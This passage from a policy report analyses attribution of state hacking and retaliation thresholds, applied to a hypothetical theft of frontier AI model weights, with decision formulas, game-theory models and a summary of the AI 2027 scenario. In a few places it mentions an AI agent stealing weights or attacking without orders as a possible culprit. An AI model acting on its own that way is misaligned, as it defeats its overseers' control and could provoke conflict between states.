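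National governments added their own statements. *Romania condemns Russian-linked cyberattacks targeting EU and NATO allies* (Marica, 2026) reports that Romania's president said FSB-controlled groups had targeted his country too. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU and NATO statements and summarised the EU's findings about Centre 16. The United States and 12 partner countries released a technical advisory on how the same unit breaks into poorly protected routers, according to Nextgov's *Russian hackers exploit weak router security to breach critical infrastructure* (2026). The advisory supports the claim that Centre 16 attacks infrastructure, but signing it did not amount to blaming the unit for the attack in Poland.

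### Joint statements on China

Allies have mostly accused China through technical advisories. In August 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners from 12 other countries linked three Chinese technology companies to a worldwide hacking campaign. Computing's *UK and allies link China-based firms to global cyber campaign* ties the campaign to Salt Typhoon, a group known for breaking into telephone networks. The NCSC's *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* describes a commercial hacking industry "with links to the Chinese intelligence services". Governments could accept that phrase without agreeing that Chinese officials had ordered any particular intrusion.

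In April 2026 the NCSC and 15 partner agencies issued advice on networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. They believed most China-linked hackers were using these networks to hide. *Cyber agencies warn organisations to guard against China-linked covert networks* (Muvija M and Tabahriti, 2026) lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain among the participating countries. The advice was mainly about defence, which probably made it easier to sign.

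In May 2025, the Czech Republic blamed China for a long intrusion into its foreign ministry's network, and the EU and NATO expressed solidarity. The Czechs could make the accusation themselves because the network was theirs, and their allies could side with them without proving the case again.

### What another signature adds

An ally's signature is evidence only if the ally might have refused to sign a false accusation. Suppose the American case against a state is 90% likely to be right. If it is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the evidence file contains a visible mistake, and each ally that reads the file then has a 50% chance of spotting it. In the remaining cases, somebody has fooled the American source and the file shows no mistake. Suppose also that allies sign whenever they find no mistake.

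| Who signs | Chance that the accusation is right |
|---|---|
| United States alone | 90% |
| United States and ten allies that take its word | 90% |
| United States and one ally that checks the file | 92% |
| United States and ten allies that each check the file | 95% |
| United States and one ally with separate evidence | 97% |

The last row assumes that the ally's own evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the accused state is guilty as if it is innocent. One ally with such evidence strengthens an accusation more than ten states that carefully read the same file, because all ten rely on one intelligence source and none can tell if that source was fooled.

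Allied governments can repeat the same false claim because they rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, handled by German intelligence, who had made the story up. An outsider who heard the claim from several governments might have thought that several intelligence services had found the laboratories.

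American confidence that Russia had hacked the Democratic Party came partly from what the Dutch had seen through their access to Cozy Bear's network. If the Netherlands had then signed a joint accusation, the public would have counted the same evidence twice.

Investigators linked the Polish attack to two different Russian services. The security company ESET studied one of the programs that wiped data and attributed it, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU. Poland's computer emergency team examined the attackers' servers and found a high degree of overlap with Static Tundra, a group that researchers associate with the FSB's Centre 16. ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions* notes that ESET had not seen how the attackers got in and thought someone else might have done that part. Britain and the EU named the FSB in their statements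 without explaining how they had decided which service was responsible.

The EU offered some evidence from other victims. It said that Centre 16 had spied on the French government since 2010 and had targeted German government bodies. If France itself traced the spying on its government, its findings are independent evidence of what the unit does, but not of what happened in Poland.

A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Elcano found that 12 of the 27 EU governments said nothing on their official Twitter accounts in support of the Ghostwriter declaration they had just approved. Some may have doubted the evidence, while others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow or had other priorities. A joint attribution would be much more informative if each government stated whether it had its own evidence, had reviewed someone else's or was only expressing support. Canada more or less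 did this in 2021 without revealing any secrets.

Allied signatures are useful for more than proving the accusation. A government that signs on an ally's word still risks its reputation and its trade with the accused state, and will find it harder to stay neutral later.

### Proposals for an independent body

An international body could check the evidence so that other countries would not have to trust the accuser. Rupp and Paulus list proposals going back to 2014, including the RAND study's proposal for a body without government members. Derian-Toth and colleagues suggest a "Transnational Attribution Institution" and agreed standards of evidence, which they hope would make attribution less political.

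The case for an independent attribution body is strongest for countries without an intelligence agency like the NSA. A small state whose ministry has had its files stolen must now persuade a powerful ally to investigate, and the ally may agree or refuse for its own reasons. Governments outside the Western alliances would also have a better option than choosing whether to believe Washington or Beijing. An innocent state could clear its name, which is almost impossible at present.

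Investigations of chemical weapons use offer a precedent. In June 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation identify who had used such weapons in Syria. In a 2020 report, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria rejected the findings, but it was a member of the organisation that made them.

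However, OPCW investigators could work from soil samples and pieces of bombs. The best evidence about a hacking operation is often an intercepted call, and governments that won't publish one are unlikely to give it to an international staff that rivals would try to infiltrate. If an accusing government withheld the call, the body might announce that the evidence was insufficient, leaving that government worse off than if it had never asked. Governments that are good at hacking would also expect complaints about their own operations.

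Governments' desire to control attribution hinders joint accusations as much as secrecy does. The EU's 27 members are close partners, but they regard attribution as a sovereign political decision and have not handed it to Brussels. At the United Nations, disagreement over attribution helped keep a group of government experts from reaching agreement in 2017. Cuba's representative objected that parts of the draft could legitimise punishment by states "claiming to be victims" of hacking. Rupp and Paulus report that later attempts to raise the subject led to little more than an agreement that the UN could consider it in future.

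A body with a narrower job might have better prospects, such as a trusted laboratory that compares a suspect AI model with a stolen one. The comparison itself would not require wiretaps or a finding about any government.

### Which allies a victim of model theft would need

After the hypothetical theft, the American government would want some allies for their evidence and others for their power to punish the state it accused. A country that hosted one of the receiving servers could seize it, or at least find out who rented it. America's Five Eyes partners would probably be the quickest to sign a joint accusation, but their signatures might add the least because they already share so much intelligence with Washington.

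Washington would need other countries' help to make the stolen model harder to use. The Netherlands and Japan make machines essential to chip production, Taiwan and South Korea make the chips, and the thief may be renting computers elsewhere in Asia or in the Gulf. EU sanctions would require all 27 members to agree. Schuetze and de Liedekerke observed in 2021 that the EU had sanctioned Russians for hacking only after at least two member states had made their own attributions, so an American assessment might not be enough. Washington would do well to start with two EU governments that can investigate for themselves.

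These allies would probably ask first for the server addresses and dates, so they could search their own networks. They would also want to know why the Americans had ruled out the contractor who resigned, the criminal gang and an AI agent acting without orders. The link to a government would be the hardest thing to show them, particularly if it rested on the recorded phone call.

Some allies would ask what the thief wanted the model for. In 2015 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed that no country should steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. If a spy agency had kept the weights for its own use, allies that run spy agencies might only express solidarity, as the EU did over SolarWinds. If the agency had passed them to a company, allies could say its government had broken the 2015 agreement. Evidence that a company received the weights,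 such as payment records or a match with a commercial model, could therefore matter to allies even if the Americans were already sure who broke in.

The victim company might object to some of this sharing. An American company, for instance, would not want French officials to learn how its best model works, because France has a rival AI developer, Mistral. The company would have less reason to object to sharing server addresses, which reveal almost nothing about the model.

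The United States could send those addresses to its allies before telling them whom it suspects. If an ally then found the same servers in its own records and traced them to the same service without prompting, its finding would be independent evidence for the accusation.

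## What public accusations achieve and how accused states reply

Even with good evidence and allies ready to join the accusation, American officials would have to decide whether to say publicly who stole the model. An accusation won't bring the weights back, so the decision depends on what else it might achieve. Egloff and Smeets point out that public attribution has no absolute measure of success, because governments do it for different reasons.

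| Purpose | What should happen if it works |
|---|---|
| Warning other targets | They fix the flaw, or find the same intruder in their own records |
| Causing friction | The hackers lose time replacing tools and servers |
| Deterring | The accused state steals less |
| Setting norms | More governments treat such thefts as unacceptable |
| Justifying a response | Voters and allies accept penalties |

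Intelligence agencies may also make accusations public because a well-publicised case makes them look good and can help them defend their budgets, though they mention this reason less often.

### Warnings and friction

Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that the agency had publicly identified the GRU as exploiting a particular software flaw because companies fix flaws faster when a state is named. Network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, and they start with those that spies are using. Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on an official's impression rather than a measurement. Blaming "a foreign intelligence service" without naming the country might have worked nearly as well.

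The best measurements concern technical traces rather than accusations. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) searched almost a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators of compromise that two leading security companies had supplied to customers. About 248,000 indicators appeared within 50 days before or after their publication, and 81% of those never appeared afterwards, apparently because the hackers had already stopped using them. For one company's indicators, activity peaked about 30 days before publication.

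After an indicator was published, the chance of sighting it on any given day fell by 3.2 percentage points. The researchers don't claim that publication caused the fall, which would happen anyway if hackers change servers every few weeks. They also couldn't check which sightings were real intrusions. But hackers may change servers that often because they expect security companies to expose them. If so, the companies are making hackers' work harder in a way this method can't detect.

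Someone who has finished copying a model no longer needs the servers he used, so publishing their addresses would do him little harm. It could still help other AI companies find his activity in old logs, if they have kept them.

Exposing tools and people seems to hurt more. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a report by graduate students, followed eight well-known hacking groups through public records and interviews. Disclosures often slowed a group for a while but rarely stopped it, and some may have pushed hackers to become more sophisticated. APT1 recovered within months of Mandiant's report, and a year after the report researchers caught it using internet domains that others had already exposed, some as early as 2011.

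### Do named states steal less?

The Columbia students found two exceptions. APT1 and another Chinese group, APT10, stopped operating after public exposure and American indictments. But analysts can only see that a group's recognisable activity has stopped. Its members may have joined another unit and picked up new tools, and the students acknowledge that a large state service can arrange this. APT10 may not have stopped at all, since the security company Symantec reported in November 2020 that it had traced a year of intrusions at Japanese companies to the group.

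Chinese hacking as a whole did decline for a time. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had been falling since mid-2014, around when American prosecutors charged the five officers of Unit 61398. FireEye attributed the decline partly to exposure and American pressure, and partly to political and military reforms in China. In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of that agreement.

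Indictments have done less to restrain Russia. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike said in its 2019 threat report that it saw no sign of indicted groups becoming less active, and gave the Russian group Fancy Bear as an example. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, but there is little dispute that Russian hacking continued.

Even a clear decline in intrusions would be hard to interpret, because hackers might fear the consequences or networks might have become harder to enter. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, argues that the United States needs better ways to separate the effects of deterrence from those of improved defences. There is also no record of the thefts that a government considered and decided against.

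Accusations might deter better when combined with penalties such as sanctions. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* describes research that found sanctions worked best against the businesses hackers depend on, such as hosting companies and contractors with customers abroad. They also worked better alongside indictments or technical warnings. Publicity can hurt a contractor that wants foreign customers much more than an intelligence officer who never travels.

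Egloff and Smeets note that a government that wants to look able to flout the rules can gain from a public accusation, while one that wants a reputation for obeying the law suffers. Accusations should therefore work best against the states that need the least restraining.

### Setting norms

Public accusations that fail to deter a particular state could still help governments establish that certain thefts are unacceptable. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that repeated official accusations can build a common practice of objecting to particular behaviour. It uses Iran's 2022 attack on Albanian government systems as an example. Albania blamed Iran that September and broke off diplomatic relations, and the United States and other allies supported Albania.

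Iranian hackers attacked Albania again within days. The FBI and CISA later judged that the second attack was likely retaliation for the accusation and the diplomatic break. Governments had agreed on a norm, but Iran did not follow it.

A norm also needs a clear rule, which is a problem for accusations of espionage. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Egloff advises governments to say what they object to and, where possible, which rule of international law the intrusion broke. After a model theft, the clearest rule to cite would be the 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets to benefit companies.

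### What voters make of an accusation

Several survey experiments have tested whether an accusation helps a government justify its response. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans about retaliation for hypothetical cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, which paired two attacks. Intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was responsible for the other. The form of retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied.

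Respondents supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain. They were also more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals, and their answers depended partly on their political party.

In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin varied the type of attack, the damage, and the certainty and timing of the attribution. Support for retaliation was high throughout, and it was affected by certainty and timing but not by the scale of the attack. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave tested what happened when politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations endorsed an accusation, and found that Americans were polarised, particularly about the threat from Russia.

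Participants in these experiments were told how certain the attribution was, which governments rarely disclose. Real voters have less information and may rely even more on what they already think of the accused. An American president who blamed China for stealing a model would probably find plenty of support for retaliation, even if the evidence was only moderate. That makes the public a poor check on a mistaken attribution. The surveys included only Americans, so they can't show whether an accusation would persuade people in India or Brazil.

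### Denial, demands for proof and counter-accusation

An accused government usually denies the charge, demands evidence and accuses the accuser of something similar. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did all three on 27 August 2026, the day after the American announcement about QTFY's hacking platforms. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that he said China opposed hacking and the American statement lacked evidence. He also called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and complained that it had never answered China's accusations. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) adds that he urged Washington to abandon double standards and help build a stable relationship in cyberspace.

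The case against the company was well documented, so Lin's complaint about evidence was unfair on that point. It was a stronger objection to the claim that QTFY was hacking for the Chinese state.

The Justice Department then corrected its list of victims, which helped him. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) shows how the press had understood the announcement. After the correction two days later, The News International ran *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that Washington had backed down, although the accusation against QTFY still stood.

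Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* helps explain why such replies work. Public debate about an incident has often gone on for weeks before a government makes an accusation, and people may already have chosen a culprit. Most of them cannot examine the evidence, which makes it easier for the accused state, rival experts and domestic politicians to offer other explanations.

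The public record is also lopsided. Hackers hide, victims keep quiet, and governments choose which cases to reveal. Most companies that investigate state hacking are based in the West and rarely expose Western operations. A reader in Beijing or Jakarta might therefore distrust an accurate American accusation because other cases never appear. Egloff regards open argument as healthy in a democracy and wants universities to investigate more cases so that better-informed people take part. Universities could help assess malware, but they could do little to check evidence such as a secret phone call.

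### The Chinese case against public accusations

China does more than deny accusations. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of essays for the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The essays give their authors' own views, but one on law explains in detail the objection that Chinese officials usually make in a sentence.

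The essay objects only to "ill-substantiated" public attribution, which blames a state without adequate evidence or a sound legal argument. It says the problem arises partly because only a few states can trace intrusions well, so they make most of the accusations and always accuse the same rivals. The law barely restrains them, since there is no clear penalty for a government that wrongly accuses another.

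The essay argues that public accusations fail to achieve even the accuser's own goals. They are so easy to make that they deter no one, and the accused state regards them as slander and feels no shame. They also stir up populism at home, which leaves leaders less room to compromise. A state that is always accused grows resentful and may eventually lash out.

The essay proposes requiring stronger evidence for graver accusations. It suggests a standard close to "clear and convincing", and at least enough evidence for others to cross-check. It also rejects the argument that, because an accused state can see its own networks best, it should have to prove its innocence. A state may be at fault for failing to stop hackers who merely operate from its territory, but the penalty should be lighter than if the state had done the hacking itself.

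Much of the essay is reasonable, and its doubts about deterrence fit the evidence. Its proposed standard is the weakest step. The essay takes "clear and convincing" from self-defence cases and says less serious disputes require less proof, yet it recommends roughly the same standard for public attribution in general. The requirement to allow cross-checking would also rule out accusations that rest on a wiretap, however good the recording, which would most benefit states that hack carefully.

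### China's own accusations

China also makes public accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Lin has since described the operation as preparation for large-scale sabotage.

China's national computer emergency centre also published a technical analysis. It blamed the NSA partly because a tool it analysed closely resembled DanderSpritz, NSA software that leaked online in 2017. The resemblance is evidence, but anyone could have downloaded and adapted the leaked software, just as anyone could have copied the Lazarus code in Olympic Destroyer.

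In an earlier case, in 2022, Chinese investigators blamed the NSA for intrusions at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, partly because nearly all the activity fell within American office hours. American prosecutors had made much the same point about Shanghai office hours in 2014, and such evidence is no stronger against the NSA than it was against China.

The NSA may well have done both. It is a large spy agency with obvious interests in China, and American officials have said it went through Chinese networks to reach North Korea. The sabotage claim is harder to support, because access for spying and access for sabotage can look the same in a log. American agencies have the same problem when they accuse the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, although they can argue that a small water utility has few secrets worth stealing.

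American silence doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States rarely comments on its intelligence operations and would probably say nothing whether or not the accusation was true. China's case should be judged the same way as an American one with similar evidence. The technical details make it worth investigating but probably fall short of the standard in the legal essay.

### The case for saying nothing

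A well-known reason for a government to stay quiet is to keep its access to the thief's network, but it may want to stay quiet even if it has no source to protect. Once a president has publicly blamed a state for stealing a frontier model, doing nothing looks weak. The surveys suggest voters would support retaliation, which makes restraint harder. A government that says nothing can wait until it knows more, or decide that no available penalty would do any good.

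A state that stays silent can also try to settle the matter privately. In the same volume, Scott Collard compares hacking to the dangerous passes that American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly made at each other during the Cold War, with fatal results. Under a 1972 agreement, the two navies raised complaints through attachés and reviewed them at annual meetings. This reduced the pressure to respond in public and helped officials tell whether a reckless captain or a deliberate policy was to blame. Collard wants similar channels for hacking, with public accusations to follow if private ones fail.

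The comparison is encouraging about rivals' ability to talk but less so about theft, because both navies wanted to avoid collisions, whereas a state that has stolen a model wants to keep it. It could keep a copy after privately promising to delete the weights, and the victim would have no reliable way to check. A private approach is more likely to work if the operators acted without orders, or if the state is willing to keep the model away from its companies in return for avoiding sanctions.

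Secrecy could also leave other AI companies unaware of how the thief got in, but the government can warn them about the method without naming the thief. The greater risk is a leak. Egloff and Smeets advise governments that can't control the information to go public first, because the press may otherwise decide when the story breaks. The theft of a frontier model would be hard to keep secret because the victim company's staff, several agencies and some allies would know about it.

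### Must naming come before retaliation?

International law does not require a state to accuse another publicly before taking countermeasures. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the state should normally call on the other to stop or make amends, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it can do all of this privately. The articles also let a state take urgent measures to protect its rights before giving that notice, and Britain has said it does not accept a duty to give notice in every case.

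Some penalties can't be kept secret. Financial sanctions have to name their targets, though not necessarily the state behind them, because banks can't freeze a company's money without knowing its name. A government can expel a diplomat or deny a chip export licence more quietly.

A government can keep its retaliation secret from the public, but it should usually tell the thief the reason for it. If the United States wiped the servers holding a stolen model and sent no message, the government that stole it might suspect a criminal gang, a technical failure or the start of a wider attack. A private message would reduce that risk and make clear that the operation was a penalty for the theft. It would not warn other states that might be planning similar thefts, so a government that wanted to deter them would eventually have to speak publicly.

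## How sure a government should be before retaliating for model theft

Investigators will rarely be certain that a foreign state took the model. They are more likely to tell officials in Washington that there is a 60% or 80% chance, and officials then have to decide whether that is enough for a protest, for sanctions or for an attack on the thief's servers. International law sets no written standard of proof for retaliation, but a short calculation gives a first answer.

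### The break-even probability

Let B be what the victim gains by punishing a guilty state, and C what it loses by punishing an innocent one, both compared with doing nothing. B might include keeping chips from the thief and discouraging the next theft. C includes the innocent state's reaction and the damage to the accuser's credibility. If p is the probability of guilt, acting is worth, on average,

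p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is more than zero when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table applies the rule to three responses. The values of B and C are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

| Response | B | C | Act if guilt is more likely than | Threshold if delay halves B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Sanctions | 10 | 15 | 60% | 75% |
| Destructive strike | 20 | 180 | 90% | 95% |

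A strike requires 90% confidence because a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good. But a response that passes its threshold is only better than doing nothing. If the government can choose only one of a protest, sanctions or a strike, sanctions are better than a protest only above about 64% confidence, and a strike is better than sanctions only above about 94%.

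Officials also have to use the probability that the specific target of retaliation was responsible. In an earlier example, investigators were 95% sure which group took the weights but only about 60% sure that a particular ministry had ordered the theft. The 60% only just meets the threshold for sanctioning the ministry. Sanctioning the hacking group depends only on the 95% figure, so officials could do that much sooner.

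### Whether to wait

A late penalty achieves less, because the thief has had time to use the model and perhaps to build a successor. The harm from punishing the wrong state doesn't shrink in the same way. Waiting therefore improves the evidence but also raises how sure a government should be before it retaliates, as the table's last column shows.

Suppose officials are 70% sure that a state is guilty, and that sanctions gain 10 if it is and lose 15 if it isn't. Sanctions now are worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. Waiting is better if the investigation will reveal the truth by the time the gain has halved, because officials will then impose sanctions only in the 70% of cases where the state is guilty and gain 5 each time, for an average of 3.5.

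But investigations seldom settle everything. If this one has a 60% chance of leaving officials 90% sure and a 40% chance of leaving them 40% sure, waiting is worth only 1.8, and they should impose sanctions now. Officials should therefore ask investigators both how sure they are today and what they expect to learn in the next two months. The case for an immediate strike is no stronger, since a strike at 70% certainty would lose 40 on average.

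### What the formula leaves out

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a guilty state retaliates against sanctions and does the victim 20 units of harm. That expected harm of 6 reduces the gain from sanctions, and the confidence needed to justify them rises from 60% to 79%. If the expected harm were more than 10, sanctions would not be worthwhile even if the state's guilt were certain. Egloff and Smeets cite research suggesting that exposing a more determined attacker is more likely to bring escalation. Even mild measures can provoke threats, as when China warned of countermeasures in the dispute over distillation.

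A government can be less sure before taking steps it can reverse. If it could lift sanctions after a month with little lasting harm, the harm from a mistake might be 5 instead of 15, and the threshold would fall to 33%. The gain might also shrink, since a thief who expects the sanctions to end soon has less to fear.

Thieves may also learn the threshold. A state that knows Washington acts at 60% confidence can try to keep that confidence at 55% by hiring a contractor or copying another group's habits. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a detailed and largely classified policy for officials, with a shorter and vaguer version for the public. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) analyses a defender that cannot attribute attacks perfectly but can signal its ability to retaliate. It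 finds that such signals sometimes deter an attacker, and that a defender can gain by keeping them noisy.

Finally, the formula applies to one suspect at a time and treats the probability of guilt as fixed. Two papers in game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others will do, go beyond these limits.

### When to tolerate an attack

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a "blame game" with one attacker and one victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Blame can include a counterattack or another penalty.

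An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. A state might not be vulnerable because it has no comparable secrets for the victim to steal in return, or because the victim can't definitively trace the attack. A victim is knowledgeable if it can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if silence would cost more than a futile accusation, perhaps because voters are furious. A victim without this knowledge has to rely on v, its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. Blame gains g if the attacker is vulnerable and costs C if it isn't, while silence costs n. The victim should therefore blame when

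v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

If the government loses nothing by staying silent, this becomes C ÷ (g + C), the same form as the break-even rule. But v is the chance that blame will hurt the attacker, not the chance that the attacker is guilty. American officials could be certain that North Korea had stolen a model and still doubt that another round of sanctions would hurt it.

The threshold for retaliating depends heavily on how much harm silence does. If g is 10 and C is 15, the threshold is 60% when silence does no harm and 40% when the harm is 5. Public anger makes silence more harmful, so it lowers the threshold even when the evidence hasn't changed. A government that tells voters early on that the investigation will be slow may find it easier to keep to its standards.

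The attacker's own calculation depends on G, its gain from attacking; l, its loss if the victim blames it; and k, its estimate of the chance that the victim is knowledgeable.

| Victim | Blame would hurt the attacker | Blame would not hurt the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Attack only if G > l, and the victim blames | Attack, and the victim blames only if silence costs more |
| Unsure, with v above the threshold | Attack only if G > l, and the victim blames | Attack, and the victim blames |
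| Unsure, with v below the threshold | Attack unless k > G ÷ l, and the victim tolerates it | Attack, and the victim tolerates it |

Peace appears only in the middle column. Edwards and colleagues use the right-hand column to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and then not responded.

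In this model, theft of frontier AI may be hard to deter because the thief's gain, G, could be enormous. If a stolen AI model is worth 100 to the thief and the thief loses 40 when blamed, no improvement in attribution will deter the theft. If the thief loses 150 when blamed, an unsure victim deters it as long as the victim's v is above the threshold, because the thief then expects blame. If v is below the threshold, the victim deters the thief only if the thief thinks the victim is more than 67% likely to be knowledgeable. The victim can increase the thief's loss by threatening something it needs, such as access to chips, or reduce its gain by defending the AI models better.

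A victim may sometimes deter an attack by improving its own attribution, going by the results of Edwards and colleagues. A vulnerable attacker will attack if it expects an unsure victim to stay silent, but it may hold back if better evidence makes the victim willing to blame it. Their conclusion that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution therefore seems too strong. It holds when the attacker is invulnerable or the prize is worth more than the penalty.

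They also warn that an accident or a third party can end peace between two states. If the victim wrongly blames a state, that state becomes a victim too and may respond. A stray AI agent could set this off without any government intending it.

### When suspects hide behind each other

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence about what happened, and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

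The defender can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. The third mistake nearly had serious consequences in 1998, when American officials attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, the defender punishes a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y, where y is the benefit of punishing the right attacker. This is the break-even rule again, in units that make B and C add up to 1. An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings:

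gain > sum over all signals of (chance of the signal after an attack − chance of it after no attack) × chance of punishment after that signal

The subtraction matters because a state that expects punishment over false alarms anyway has less to lose by attacking.

The probability that a suspect is guilty depends on how often each suspect attacks, so when one state becomes more aggressive, the others are less likely to be blamed. Suppose thefts by states X and Y leave the same traces, and X steals twice as often as Y. After a theft, the chance that Y did it is 33%. If X starts stealing four times as often as Y, that chance falls to 20%. Y then faces less risk of retaliation, so it steals more.

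Always punishing the usual suspect therefore has a drawback, even when that suspect is often guilty. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always hit back at Russia and China first would let North Korea and Iran attack without fear of punishment.

If one attacker can pose as another, the model predicts that it will more often imitate attackers who are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because evidence against them is especially convincing. Investigators of a stolen AI model should therefore be most careful when the evidence points to the state everyone expected.

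### When better detection weakens deterrence

Many improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does catching more attacks whose source is obvious. Catching more attacks of every kind also helps, as long as the defender remains as good as before at telling attackers apart. But catching more attacks can weaken deterrence if the additional ones are especially hard to attribute.

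Baliga and colleagues give an example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. In the example, Iran punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect attacked.

| Attacker | Iran misses the attack | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before Iran improves its detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, afterwards | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
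| Saudi Arabia, before and afterwards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran punishes both kinds of attack.

Then Iran starts catching the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only about 38% of Saudi-looking attacks would be Saudi, so Iran stops punishing them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, and some of its attacks look Israeli. The chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to about 62%, so Iran stops punishing those too. Both countries now attack whenever they can, although Iran catches more attacks than before.

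An AI company could cause similar trouble by installing alarms for unusual transfers without keeping better records of who started them. If the newly detected thefts looked like another state's work, they could make clearer cases harder to attribute. The alarms would still be worth having because they might let the company stop a theft in progress, a benefit the model doesn't include. But the company should improve its access logs at the same time.

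Seeking certainty can also lead to more attacks. In a second example, the United States initially punishes some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers when it is 50% sure that they are real. Analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which they find in a third of the attacks they detect. Finding the snippet proves guilt, but not finding it is now a reason for doubt, and at the old rate of attack the chance of guilt without it falls to 40%. The United States becomes more reluctant to punish cases without the snippet, and North Korea attacks in 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%. Officials who have once seen a recorded phone call prove a theft might make the same mistake by treating every later case without a recording as weak.

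The model's results on weapons are less convincing. In the model, adding a more destructive response always improves deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender is tempted to use the milder one when unsure who attacked. But a guilty attacker in the model never retaliates, so this result is a poor guide to striking a nuclear power.

The most useful result is that a defender able to commit in advance to a retaliation policy should retaliate more often after some signals, but not necessarily after all of them. In one example, the defender stops retaliating after middling evidence and retaliates more often after strong evidence, and attacks fall. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky turned this result into policy advice in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which imagines the theft of plans for a fighter jet. The paper recommends aggressive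 retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

### What scenario writers expect

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast, describes a theft much like the one considered here. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model owned by the company OpenBrain. OpenBrain's security is level 3 on RAND's scale, roughly where outside reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. An AI monitoring agent notices the transfer, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese developer.

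Real officials would probably have more doubts than those in the scenario. The thieves use an employee's legitimate access to take about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, and they disguise where the pieces are going, all in less than two hours. These methods would leave investigators with the usual questions about the employee, and Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time. China may be the most likely thief, but the scenario leaves out the weeks Washington would need to rule out the others.

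AI 2027 is less optimistic about retaliation. In its scenario, DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks, so the American cyberattacks do little immediate damage, and the United States and China reposition military forces around Taiwan. The break-even rule can account for the chance that a strike fails. If a strike has only a one in four chance of working, its expected gain falls from 20 to 5, and the confidence needed to retaliate rises from 90% to 97%.

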